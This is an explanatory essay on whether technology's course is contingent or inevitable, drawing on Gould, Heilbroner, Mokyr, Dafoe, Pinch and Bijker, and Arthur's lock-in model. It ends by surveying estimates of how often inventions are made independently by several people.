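# How contingent is technology, and can the long-term future be steered?

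## What it means for technology to be contingent

Would technology have developed much as it did whatever people chose, or could it have turned out quite differently? The usual way of posing this question comes from biology. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life to the distant past, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. He called this replaying life's tape. If every replay came out much like the original, then what happened more or less had to happen. Gould expected replays to turn out very differently, and doubted that anything like human beings would evolve again in a million of them.

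Gould was inconsistent about how the tape would be replayed, as Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. Sometimes he described restarting it from exactly the same point, and sometimes he described changing something small at the start. An exact rerun would test whether chance alone can change the course of history, while a rerun with a small change would test how heavily later events depend on earlier ones. Both versions concern whether the outcome depends on a history that did not have to happen.

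Biologists can test whether evolution repeats itself by letting identical populations of bacteria evolve separately under identical conditions. In the experiments that Blount and colleagues reviewed, the populations often ended up about equally fit but differed more in their particular traits and genes, so whether evolution repeats itself depends partly on how closely one looks at the result. In one experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen, even after more than 65,000 generations. Further replays showed that this depended on particular mutations having come first.

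Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, applied the same thought experiment to machines. In *What Technology Wants*, he wrote that if people could rewind history, a very similar sequence of inventions should roll out every time. That is roughly the reverse of Gould's answer, but Kelly means inventions in broad outline. In his essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, he calls the electric incandescent light bulb inevitable, citing a count of 23 people who invented one before Edison. He does not think a bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo was inevitable, though most people who want to read after dark will not care about the difference.

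### Four terms

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on particular events or choices and could have turned out otherwise. Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, gives the example of missing a bus he would have caught had he not stopped to buy a coffee. The stop changed very little if another bus comes in ten minutes, but it changed the whole evening if that was the last bus.

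Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely outside human choice and that its development shapes society. An everyday version is the claim that the typewriter brought women into office work. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's reply that Japan also had women office workers, with practically no help from typewriters.

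Convergence means that different starting points, or separate societies, lead to the same technology. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, so its resting place doesn't show where it started. This analogy comes from *Replaying Life's Tape*, an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Convergence has many real examples in biology. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that at least 49 separate animal lineages have evolved organs for detecting light.

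Path dependence describes a process in which early events, even small ones, affect where it ends up. The standard example is under most people's fingers. The moving parts of mechanical typewriters clashed and jammed, and on the account in *Perspectives on Path Dependence* the makers arranged the keys to reduce the problem by slowing the typist down. Computers have nothing to jam, and they kept the arrangement. (Economists dispute how much typing speed this has cost anyone.)

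*King Kong and Cold Fusion*, by the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001), offers a way to see how convergence and path dependence fit together. It explains that, for an economist, contingency is about how many stable states or paths a system has. If there is only one, accidents cause delays and detours, but the system returns to where it was going. If there are several, a small shock can decide which one the system settles into. A slight nudge at the start can put a marble in a different hollow if it is dropped on an egg carton instead of into a bowl.

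### Technology's course and society's course

The definition of technological determinism above combines two claims, and a lot of confusion comes from treating them as one. Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Readers have often taken this as a summary of determinism. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, distinguished two claims in it. One is that machines make history, meaning that technical change is the most important cause of social change. The other is that technical change is autonomous, meaning that it has no social causes.

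A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Even if every society that took up industry was bound to arrive at steam power, it would not follow that steam power produces capitalists. Heilbroner noted that the Soviet Union called itself socialist but ran on much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written "industrial manager". Conversely, machinery could transform every society it reaches and still be the product of social choices. On MacKenzie's reading of *Capital*, that was Marx's own considered view of the factory system. Even the hand-mill is a poor example, since the historian Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they preferred central water-mills, which made it easier to extract dues.

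Heilbroner treated the claims separately. He thought that the technology of production follows a roughly fixed sequence, because each stage needs the knowledge and skills of the one before. No society, he argued, reaches hydroelectric plants without first mastering the steam-mill. He made a weaker claim about society, a "soft determinism" in which machines set requirements for the workforce and how managers supervise it but leave much of the politics open. He was sure that a computer-based society would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

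Historians have since tended to doubt that technical change is autonomous. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, those who look closely at where technologies come from generally find social products that democracies could control. This does not quite rule out a fixed course, however, because social forces can fix one. Mokyr describes a free-market version of inevitability in which competition would have replaced any missing inventor or industrialist with another. The forces in this version are all social, yet no individual can do much about the result. Competition is also central to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's typology of determinist theories.

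### Five questions, asked of radio

Even the claim about technology's own course involves several questions: whether a technology appears at all, when it appears, in what order relative to other technologies, in which design, and who controls it and for what purpose. The answers can differ for the same invention, and radio is a good example because its answers differ so much.

That radio would appear at all seems the least contingent part of its history. Radio waves are part of nature, and nineteenth-century experimenters repeatedly came across them by accident. In 1875 Thomas Edison noticed that a vibrating spark gap set off sparks in apparatus several feet away, and announced a new "etheric force". In 1879 David Edward Hughes heard the sparks from one device in a separate portable microphone. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated the waves properly in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi then turned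 them into a communication system. With so many people experimenting with sparks, it is hard to imagine radio staying undiscovered. Mokyr reasons the same way about the European discovery of America. The continent was there to be found, he argues, and given fifteenth-century ships and European greed and curiosity, somebody would have made the voyage.

Mokyr's reasoning, however, depends on the background knowledge already existing, and he doubts that other civilisations would have developed the light bulb had the West never discovered electricity. The word "appear" is also ambiguous. On his site The Technium, Kelly distinguishes a technology existing once, as a prototype, from its being widely adopted, and grants that the inevitability of technology is trivial in the first sense. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. As Heilbroner observed, making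 one machine is very different from having the metalworking to build engines that do useful work.

The timing of radio was less fixed. Other people convinced Hughes that he was hearing ordinary electrical induction, a known effect. If they had been less persuasive, work on radio might have started most of a decade earlier. If everything afterwards had moved up by the same amount, regular broadcasting, which began around 1920, would have reached some households before the First World War. Nobody can say what difference that would have made, but it might not have been small.

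Nature and engineering forced part of the order of events. Hughes needed a microphone to hear anything, so his observation could hardly have come before inventors began developing microphones for the telephone. Other parts of the order look less strict. Radio arrived after telegraph lines, so its early users treated it as a telegraph without the wires. Order also matters for safety. Anyone with a receiver can listen in, so an army that adopts radio before it has good ciphers is worse off than one that had the ciphers first.

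A technology's design can also be contingent. Early radio equipment sent on-off signals such as Morse code, mostly from one point to another. Devices that could carry sound came in the early 1900s and made broadcasting possible, in which one station transmits and many households only receive. The physics allows either arrangement. A country where ordinary household sets could also transmit would still have had radio, but its public life would probably have been rather different.

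The most striking evidence concerns who controls a technology. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with and without access to radio. They found that when the Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour, Nazi popularity grew more slowly where people could receive it. Within five weeks of Hitler becoming chancellor and the Nazis taking over the broadcasts, the effect had reversed, and radio added to the Nazi vote in the election of March 1933. The technology itself could not have changed much in that time. The effect also depended on the audience, since Nazi broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism was historically high and backfired where it was historically low.

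### Why longtermists need an answer

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its supporters usually start from how many more people may live in the future than are alive now. To act on the view, though, they need to know which results would have come about regardless. As Moynihan puts it, an action matters only if its consequences would not otherwise have happened, and it matters more the longer they last. If someone brings radio into the world nine years early, those years may be worth a great deal to the people living through them. But if radio was coming anyway, and the early start changed nothing else, then from the tenth year on the world is just as it would have been, and the achievement counts for very little over a thousand years. Someone who lastingly changes who controls a technology may do far more good or harm to the distant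 future. Philosophers formalize this in the SPC framework, which multiplies an outcome's significance by its persistence and its contingency.

Moynihan argues that for much of history people could reasonably suppose that, in endless time and space, everything possible happens somewhere, again and again. In 1872 the French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui wrote that each of us has doubles on other worlds, wearing the same clothes. If Blanqui was right, no loss is final and no choice makes a permanent difference to the universe as a whole. Longtermism therefore depends on some possibilities never coming to pass. It also depends on some of the possibilities that people can still affect being lasting ones, and whether technology offers any of these is an empirical question.

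### One history

Whether the course of technology is inevitable or contingent is a question of fact, but nobody can test it directly because history has happened only once. Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving it inevitable would require rerunning history and getting the same inventions in roughly the same order. Proving it contingent would also require a rerun, one that produced different inventions.

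Biologists have the same problem with life on Earth. Orgogozo describes how they break the big question into smaller ones about events that have happened more than once, in nature or in the laboratory. For instance, mammals evolved separately in Australia and in the Americas, so biologists can compare the results. Researchers who study technology do much the same. They count inventions that several people made independently, compare societies that had no contact, run small experiments, and trace how one design beat another.

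Each of these methods has limits. Edison, Hughes and Hertz all came across radio waves at around the same time, which suggests that radio did not depend on any one of them. But all three drew on the same European and American knowledge of electricity, so their example cannot show that a world without that knowledge would also have found radio. Comparing societies that had no contact with each other avoids this problem, but there are few such societies, and none developed radio on its own. Experiments can be rerun as often as the budget allows, but on a scale far smaller than a civilisation. The history of a single design can reveal an accident at a decisive moment, but not whether a later accident would have reversed its effect.

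Selection bias is another worry. Orgogozo complains that biologists tend to pick striking cases of convergence and then look for shared conditions that would explain them. For example, many animals in snowy places are white, presumably for camouflage, but the snow flea lives on snow and is black. A list of white animals doesn't show how many exceptions like this there are. Similarly, a list of inventions that several people made independently doesn't show how many inventions only one person made.

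Hindsight makes the techniques that people adopted seem more plausible than the ones they dropped. In 2001, Mokyr gave the dirigible and the electric car as examples of machines that people dismiss as things that "never could have been". Carmakers now sell electric cars by the million, though the dirigible has not made a similar comeback.

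## Theories of why technology converges or diverges

The simplest theory of convergence is that inventors can only build with what they already have. Making a radio requires wire, for example, and making much wire requires a way of drawing metal. If most inventions depend on earlier ones like this, societies that keep inventing should develop them in roughly the same order, whatever their goals. Heilbroner's defense of a fixed sequence of technologies is based on this idea.

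### Inventions that need other inventions

Heilbroner argues that the technology people use can hardly be more advanced than their knowledge allows, and is often less advanced. Medieval hand-mills, for example, were well behind the best medieval engineering. A lack of skill can hold people back even when they have the knowledge. James Watt understood steam well enough, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder.

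Even a clever workshop cannot build an engine on its own, because it depends on other industries for metal and tools. Those industries have to specialise, which takes capital that a society builds up slowly. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, but the industries that could have made it did not yet exist.

As evidence for the sequence, Heilbroner pointed out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. He also noted that technology makes few leaps, since nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead. He called this evidence suggestive, and it is no stronger than that. His own footnote on prediction cites a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. The absence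 of leaps is better established, but it does not show that there is only one path, because technology could also develop gradually along several.

Some technologies have to come in a particular order because one depends on another, but others could have come in a different order. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was then running a safety and governance team at Google DeepMind, gave an example of each in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He finds it hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power, but he thinks somebody could have invented the seatbelt before the car, since making one does not require an engine.

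An invention's dependence on earlier technology can also narrow down when it appears. Dafoe observes that some of the main ideas for training neural networks were developed long before they were much use, because computing was too expensive. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably soon have made any breakthrough that was still missing. On this argument, an invention cannot come before its ingredients are affordable, and it is unlikely to come long afterwards because so many people are able to try.

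All of this assumes that people keep trying to improve technology. Heilbroner knew that many societies had put little effort into production technology, and admitted that nobody understood why. He therefore restricted technological determinism to a period he called "high capitalism and low socialism". Before capitalism, he argued, no institution steadily directed inventiveness towards production. Under capitalism, each firm adopts whatever cuts its costs, and everyone else experiences the combined result as an outside force that nobody chose. He thought the same would happen in a socialist economy that aimed to maximise output. Societies can therefore enter and leave this form of determinism, and Heilbroner expected it to remain a problem until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

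### Competition between societies

Dependency doesn't explain why a society would adopt a useful machine rather than do without it. Neither do several other ideas that people call determinist, which Dafoe sorts into types. "Technological politics" means that people design technology to serve their aims, as when planners gave Paris long straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes hard to change after people have invested money in it, as with American cities that spread out around the car. Another type emphasises unintended consequences, with societies adopting one invention after another without foreseeing the effects. All of these could shape a society and still leave almost any outcome possible.

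The type that Dafoe defends, military-economic adaptationism, does give technology a direction. Suppose a new technology would make any group that used it richer or stronger in war. Many groups may ignore it without consequence until one adopts it and gains an advantage. Its rivals must then adopt the technology too, or gradually lose resources to that group. Either way the technology spreads, even if most people would have preferred a world without it. Critics of determinism often say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that competition forces people through it.

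Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and kept most of the outside world away for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and heavy guns, and promised to return with more. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors were sending people abroad to learn Western industry. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that Japan did choose a different path, but the choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that being an island probably gave Japan more time, whereas a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner.

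Dafoe also takes an economic example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local power stations, which arguably suited its politics better than a national system. It gave them up when the extra cost became too high.

Wiblin objected that fear of a French invasion does not shape how modern Britain plans its cities or housing. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined, but he thinks people often respond to it before it arrives. Aircraft designers can learn that a plane's wings are bad by testing them in a wind tunnel, without crashing the plane. Governments and firms can likewise imagine losing to a rival and change course in advance.

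That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. A ruler who modernises from fear of the neighbours may do exactly the same things as one who believes in national greatness, and Dafoe concedes that a historian could credit either motive. It is easier to check whether sheltered societies hold out longer than exposed ones. The theory also doesn't cover anything that gives no competitive advantage, so it can't explain why two civilisations would arrive at the same board games.

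### Close up and from a distance

Many sociologists and historians of technology reject this way of thinking. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the best-known alternative, the social construction of technology, in 1984. They ask what each group with a stake in a new device thinks it is for. Their main example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and rather dangerous, while many women and older riders avoided it because of the danger. Pinch and Bijker conclude that a historian cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because people at the time still disagreed about what working meant.

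On their account, the design stays open until "closure", when the groups stop disagreeing. Air-filled tyres appeared in the late 1880s as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and laughed at the tyres until riders who used them began winning races. The tyres had solved a problem racers did care about, how to go faster, and they helped the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle replace the high-wheeler.

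This history shows that nobody at the time could predict the bicycle's eventual design. It is weaker evidence that the design could have turned out differently. Air tyres were faster, and anyone who raced bicycles would probably have found out before long. Stronger evidence would be a country whose riders had settled on a different standard bicycle and kept it.

Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for this kind of work, and was told that determinism was a straw man. He noticed that researchers who follow particular decisions closely tend to conclude that people shaped the outcome, while those who study centuries of growth or warfare tend to find trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some find that wind makes ripples and others that thrown stones make waves, while an eccentric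 colleague reports that the water rises when the moon is overhead. The colleague can't explain how the moon does this, but the pattern is real. Dafoe proposes that military and economic competition drives the long-run trends.

The analogy works because ripples don't affect tides. If a ripple could sometimes change a tide's direction, accidents would still matter at a larger scale. Some theories of divergence describe how small accidents could change the direction of technology in this way.

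### Knowledge that might not have existed

Pinch and Bijker's accidents happen while people are settling on a design. Mokyr also looks for them earlier. He distinguishes a technique, which is a set of instructions for getting something useful out of nature, from its epistemic base, which is the knowledge of nature that the instructions rely on. This knowledge includes science, but also how levers behave, how plants grow and a good deal of folklore. History could then have gone differently at three points: people might never have acquired the knowledge, never have turned it into a technique, or never have adopted the technique.

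The epistemic base also helps to explain why some inventions lead to little further progress. Sometimes people know that a technique works but know nothing about why. They usually found it by luck and have little idea what to change, so improvements soon run out. With a broader base, inventors can search deliberately, and one improvement is more likely to lead to another.

Heilbroner gives an example of countries converging on an invention but differing in whether they adopted it. The French introduced a system of interchangeable parts, and the English later did so independently, but neither country had enough government interest or demand to sustain it. The system succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

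Heilbroner and Mokyr disagree most about whether scientific knowledge develops similarly in different societies. Heilbroner suggested, cautiously and in a footnote, that it had developed along roughly parallel lines in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and the modern West. Mokyr holds that Western knowledge of nature was no deeper than that of the Chinese or the Aztecs, but was different enough that without the West there would probably never have been antibiotics, nuclear reactors or digital computers. Heilbroner's cases are not fully independent, since Arab scholars built on Greek work and Europeans built on both. Mokyr's evidence is mostly about which society made an advance first, and others might have made the same advance later.

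Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract the time and place of innovations from Wikipedia articles covering all of human history. For much of that history, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of the world's innovations. This is what Mokyr would expect if modern technology depended on one region's unusual stock of knowledge. It is also what anyone would expect if one region got ahead and the rest found it easier to copy. (Wikipedia may also cover some regions' inventions better than others'.)

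Pickering (2009), in *Science, Contingency and Ontology*, argues that nature contains indefinitely many reliable effects, and that the ones a civilisation finds depend on its instruments and aims. He is arguing against a natural reply to Mokyr, which is that nature is the same everywhere, so anyone who investigates it for long enough will find the same laws. In 1856 William Henry Perkin patented a recipe for mauve, a purple dye. Pickering, who trained as a physicist, believes that anyone anywhere in the universe who mixed the same chemicals would get the dye, but they would first need to have the chemicals and want a dye.

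The dye example is persuasive, but it is less clear whether it extends to all of physics. Pickering cites two physicists whose experiments pointed to opposite conclusions about whether quarks could exist on their own, but one of them may simply have been wrong. Widely useful effects, such as those of electricity, also seem easier to discover than purple dye, because they matter to people with very different aims.

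### Too many combinations to try

Many theorists think of invention as combining things that already exist. People have used this idea to argue both that technology is inevitable and that it is contingent.

The argument for inevitability starts with how quickly combinations of ideas multiply. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 possible pairs. In the example, only 1 per cent of the pairs are any good, since most are things like chicken ice cream. That adds 49 ideas, each of which can form new pairs. The next round adds only about 61 more, but a few rounds later there are more than 150 million new pairs to try.

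Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. In the model, people tinker with the goods around them and occasionally make something useful. After a very long period of slow change, a sudden takeoff occurs with probability one. The takeoff does not seem to require a profit motive, so their explanation depends less on capitalism than Heilbroner's does. They claim only that the takeoff had to happen somewhere at some time, not that it had to happen in eighteenth-century Britain. They think the same process had been running for at least 200,000 years, so the timing is fairly open. The model also leaves open what people would invent.

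The argument for contingency starts from the same arithmetic. If a combination can contain any number of ideas, each new idea doubles the number of combinations, because every existing combination can either include it or leave it out. With 266 ideas, there are about as many combinations as atoms in the observable universe. By comparison, the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories.

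Testing combinations also costs money. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have covered about 21 million tests, far fewer than the 150 million pairs in the example. Somebody has to decide which pairs to test, and different people might choose differently.

Clancy recognises in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that a large space of possible inventions does not by itself make history contingent. People must also explore the space patchily, so that they miss many good inventions, and the inventions they do find must keep any early lead they get. He thinks both conditions hold, and that path dependence in technology is therefore probably quite strong.

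He also thinks it has limits. The space is enormous, but the useful part of it may be small. People can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. And inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never came to his mind, as if they had already been screened out.

Clancy concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will tend to appear eventually. This is sensible, but a lot depends on how small the useful part of the space of possible technologies is, which nobody has mapped. The ability to look ahead may also weaken. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become worse at sorting through ideas as the number of ideas grows. They doubt that even AI could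 keep up indefinitely. If they are right, people will explore a shrinking fraction of what is possible, and the choice of where to look could matter more than it did in the past.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The remaining step in Clancy's argument is that early leads last. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when everyone chooses sensibly and neither design is better at the start.

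Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Makers may improve a design as they gain experience with it, or users may benefit directly from one another. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when connecting lines use it too. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market like this would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but this left open which firm that would be. Arthur later addressed the question by treating the market's growth as a process that random events can push one way or the other.

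In a small version of the model from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), people arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Each person is equally likely to be an A-lover, who values A at 10 and B at 8, or a B-lover, who values B at 10 and A at 8. Each design also gains 1 in value for every person who has already chosen it.

Suppose four people have chosen A and one has chosen B, and the next person to choose is a B-lover. Design B is worth 10 + 1 = 11 to her, and A is worth 8 + 4 = 12, so she chooses A. That raises A's lead from three to four, which gives the next B-lover even more reason to choose A, and everybody chooses A from then on. If the lead had been only two, the designs would have been worth the same to her, and she would have chosen B, because in this version people who face a tie stick with their own favourite.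 Design lock-in therefore requires a lead of at least three.

How long does it take? The first arrival always gives one design a lead of one. Now take the next two arrivals together. There is a one in four chance that both favour the leading design, which brings its lead to three. If they split, the lead is still one. If both favour the trailing design, that design now leads by one. So each pair of arrivals has a one in four chance of ending the contest, and otherwise leaves things as they were, with one of the designs ahead by one. On average this takes four pairs, or eight people, and the first arrival makes nine. (If people settled ties by tossing a coin, the average would be a little over six.)

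Each design wins half the time. The order of arrival can decide the result even when the people are the same. If three A-lovers arrive before three B-lovers, all six choose A, but if the B-lovers arrive first, all six choose B. The first person to arrive raises the chance of their favourite winning from one half to two thirds.

The more popular design can also lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a web page on the mathematics, gives a formula for unequal numbers of A-lovers and B-lovers. The formula implies that if 60 per cent of arrivals are A-lovers, B still takes the whole market about 23 per cent of the time.

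The design with more potential can also lose. Suppose B improves by 2 for each adopter while A still improves by 1. If the first three arrivals are A-lovers, a one in eight chance, everyone afterwards chooses A. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 110 to an A-lover. If those hundred people had chosen B, it would have been worth 208 to the same person. Yet each person chose the option that was better for them at the time.

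Without increasing returns, the accidents average out. If earlier adopters add nothing, A-lovers always choose A and B-lovers always choose B, so each design's market share settles towards one half, even after an early run of A-lovers. If each adopter instead makes the chosen design less attractive by 1, perhaps because it becomes crowded or expensive, a lead of three sends everyone to the other design. The gap therefore never exceeds three, and the market again ends up evenly split. Arthur wrote in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that under increasing returns, small events "are not always averaged away".

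Intervening also costs more as A's lead grows. A subsidy for B worth slightly more than 1 would win back the B-lovers when A leads by three, but it would have to be worth more than 48 when A leads by fifty. Arthur adds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect a design to win have a reason to choose it now.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated, because some paths were much more viable than others. The model allows for this. If everyone valued A at 10 and B at 8, nobody would ever choose B, so chance could not affect the outcome. Lock-in also fails if the gains from adoption level off before they reach 2, because people who prefer B then keep choosing it. Arthur proved that chance can decide between designs under certain conditions, but economists have argued for decades about how often real technologies meet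 those conditions, in cases such as the QWERTY keyboard and nuclear reactor design.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What people should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency between inventions (Heilbroner) | Separate societies reach technologies in a similar order, and inventions follow soon after their ingredients become available | Societies that skip supposedly necessary stages, or inventions that nobody makes for centuries although many people have the means and the motive |
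| Military-economic competition (Dafoe) | Useful technologies spread fastest among exposed rivals, and refusals last longest in sheltered places | A society under heavy competition that refuses a clearly advantageous technology for generations and loses nothing by it |
| Social construction (Pinch and Bijker) | Places with different users settle on different designs | The same design winning everywhere, however much the users differ |
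| Contingent knowledge (Mokyr) | Independent inventors turn out to share the same background knowledge | A society with a separate tradition of knowledge arriving at the same science-based machines |
| A large, patchily explored space (Clancy) | The major kinds of technology recur, with different timing, order and details | Separate societies whose technologies match in detail, or have almost nothing in common |
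| Increasing returns (Arthur) | Reruns produce different winners where adoption makes a design more attractive, and much the same shares where it does not | The same design winning every rerun, whoever chose first |

Some observations fit nearly all of these theories. Two Europeans inventing the same thing in the same year is consistent with Heilbroner's and Mokyr's theories, and also with Arthur's, since his model begins after both designs exist. The same invention by a society that had no contact with Europe, such as the Aztecs before the Spanish arrived, would have been much more informative.

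## Counts of independent invention

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Sociologists call each case a multiple. The telephone is probably the best-known example. Alexander Graham Bell filed for his patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and the legal fight over the invention lasted until 1879. In the 1880s Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out the same way to extract aluminium with an electric current. In the 1930s Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each invented the jet engine.

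If Bell had fallen ill that winter, people would presumably still have had telephones before long, because Gray was developing one too. If most inventions had a second inventor close behind the first, it would be hard to argue that technology depended on particular inventors. A few famous examples can't show whether most did, so researchers have tried to count how many inventions were made independently by more than one person.

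### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person, collected mostly from histories of science. Some match very closely, such as the four astronomers' discoveries of sunspots in 1611. Others match only loosely. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is on the list because three botanists reached similar results in 1900, 35 years after him. The entry for aluminium names Cowles as well as Hall and Héroult, although the Cowles process made aluminium alloys rather than the pure metal.

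Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected some 260 cases and went much further in 1961. He argued that discoveries made only once needed explaining, rather than multiples, which people had usually treated as the curious cases. He held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", a line quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a series of blog posts. In the summary of the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton saw single discoveries as forestalled multiples, which somebody else would have made if the first discoverer had not got there sooner.

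Merton pointed out that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown when he died, and others made them again. He also took scientists' anxiety about priority as a sign that they expected rivals. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple, since many people had come upon it, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein. He thought a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so losing one would slow science down without changing its direction.

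Cavendish's unpublished work is good evidence, because nobody could have read it and given up on the same problems. The anxiety about priority is weaker evidence, since scientists can worry about rivals who don't exist. The larger problem is that "in principle" makes Merton's claim very hard to refute, because whenever a discovery has only one discoverer, he can say that others would have made it if they hadn't been forestalled.

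The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later spent a decade searching by hand and found 1,434 multiples. His collection is the largest of its kind, but it does not show what fraction of inventions were multiples.

### From lists to rates

Estimating the rate of independent invention requires a sample of ideas that weren't chosen because they were multiples. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to get one. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether other researchers had ever published their results first. About 63 per cent said this had happened at least once, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the risk of being beaten to publication over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

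Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Teams normally deposit a confidential record in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins at the same time. This was true of 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6 per cent of new technical words in evolutionary medicine were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks that figure is too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and puts the rate of simultaneous scientific discovery at 2 to 3 per cent.

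Michaël Bikard was more interested in finding good examples than in estimating a rate. He reasoned that if later authors keep citing the same two papers together in a single bracket, the two papers probably contain the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs of these "idea twins" in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million mostly medical papers, or roughly one pair for every 2,700 papers. Many of the twins appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal. His method could only detect a pair if each paper had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available.

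Patent records give both lower and higher estimates of how common independent invention is. The lower one comes from disputes over who invented something first. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, and when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a formal contest called an interference. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one involved independent invention, they would amount to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

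The higher number is for reinvention over a longer period. Within about a decade, examiners had cited 14 per cent of a large sample of patents as a reason to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many applicants get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of these rejections end the application, and 57 per cent of 14 per cent is about 8 per cent. He hesitates to put much weight on this figure, because some of the rejected applicants may have been copying, while other people who could have reinvented something searched the patent records first and so didn't try.

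Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, got far higher rates by looking only at major inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline and looked up who else had worked on each. For 105 of them (55 per cent), he found some other plausibly independent effort. For 72 (38 per cent), more than one person had succeeded or come close. Seven people in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The rates varied little over the period or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

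### Why the rates differ so much

| Sample | What counts as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 (Potter) | Another plausible description, serious attempt or success | 55% |
| The same inventions (Potter) | More than one success or near-success | 38% |
| US patents issued 1999–2007 (Clancy's estimate) | A later application that failed because the patent already existed | At most about 8% in a decade |
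| Protein structures, 1999–2017 (Hill and Stein) | Two teams working on closely related proteins at once | 2.9% |
| Academics' research projects, 1966 (Hagstrom) | Somebody else published the result first | About 2.5% |
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | A formal contest over who invented first | About 0.02% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in how similar two inventions must be to count as the same. A patent interference required them to be substantively the same, whereas Potter counts a patent that Julius Lilienfeld filed in 1926 for something like a transistor. Lilienfeld probably never built one and could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Including his patent is reasonable when asking whether somebody else would have thought of the transistor, but not when asking whether somebody else would have built it by 1948.

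The samples also differ in how important the inventions are. Most patents and papers are minor, while Potter's sample consists of inventions that Wikipedia's editors think changed history. Important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

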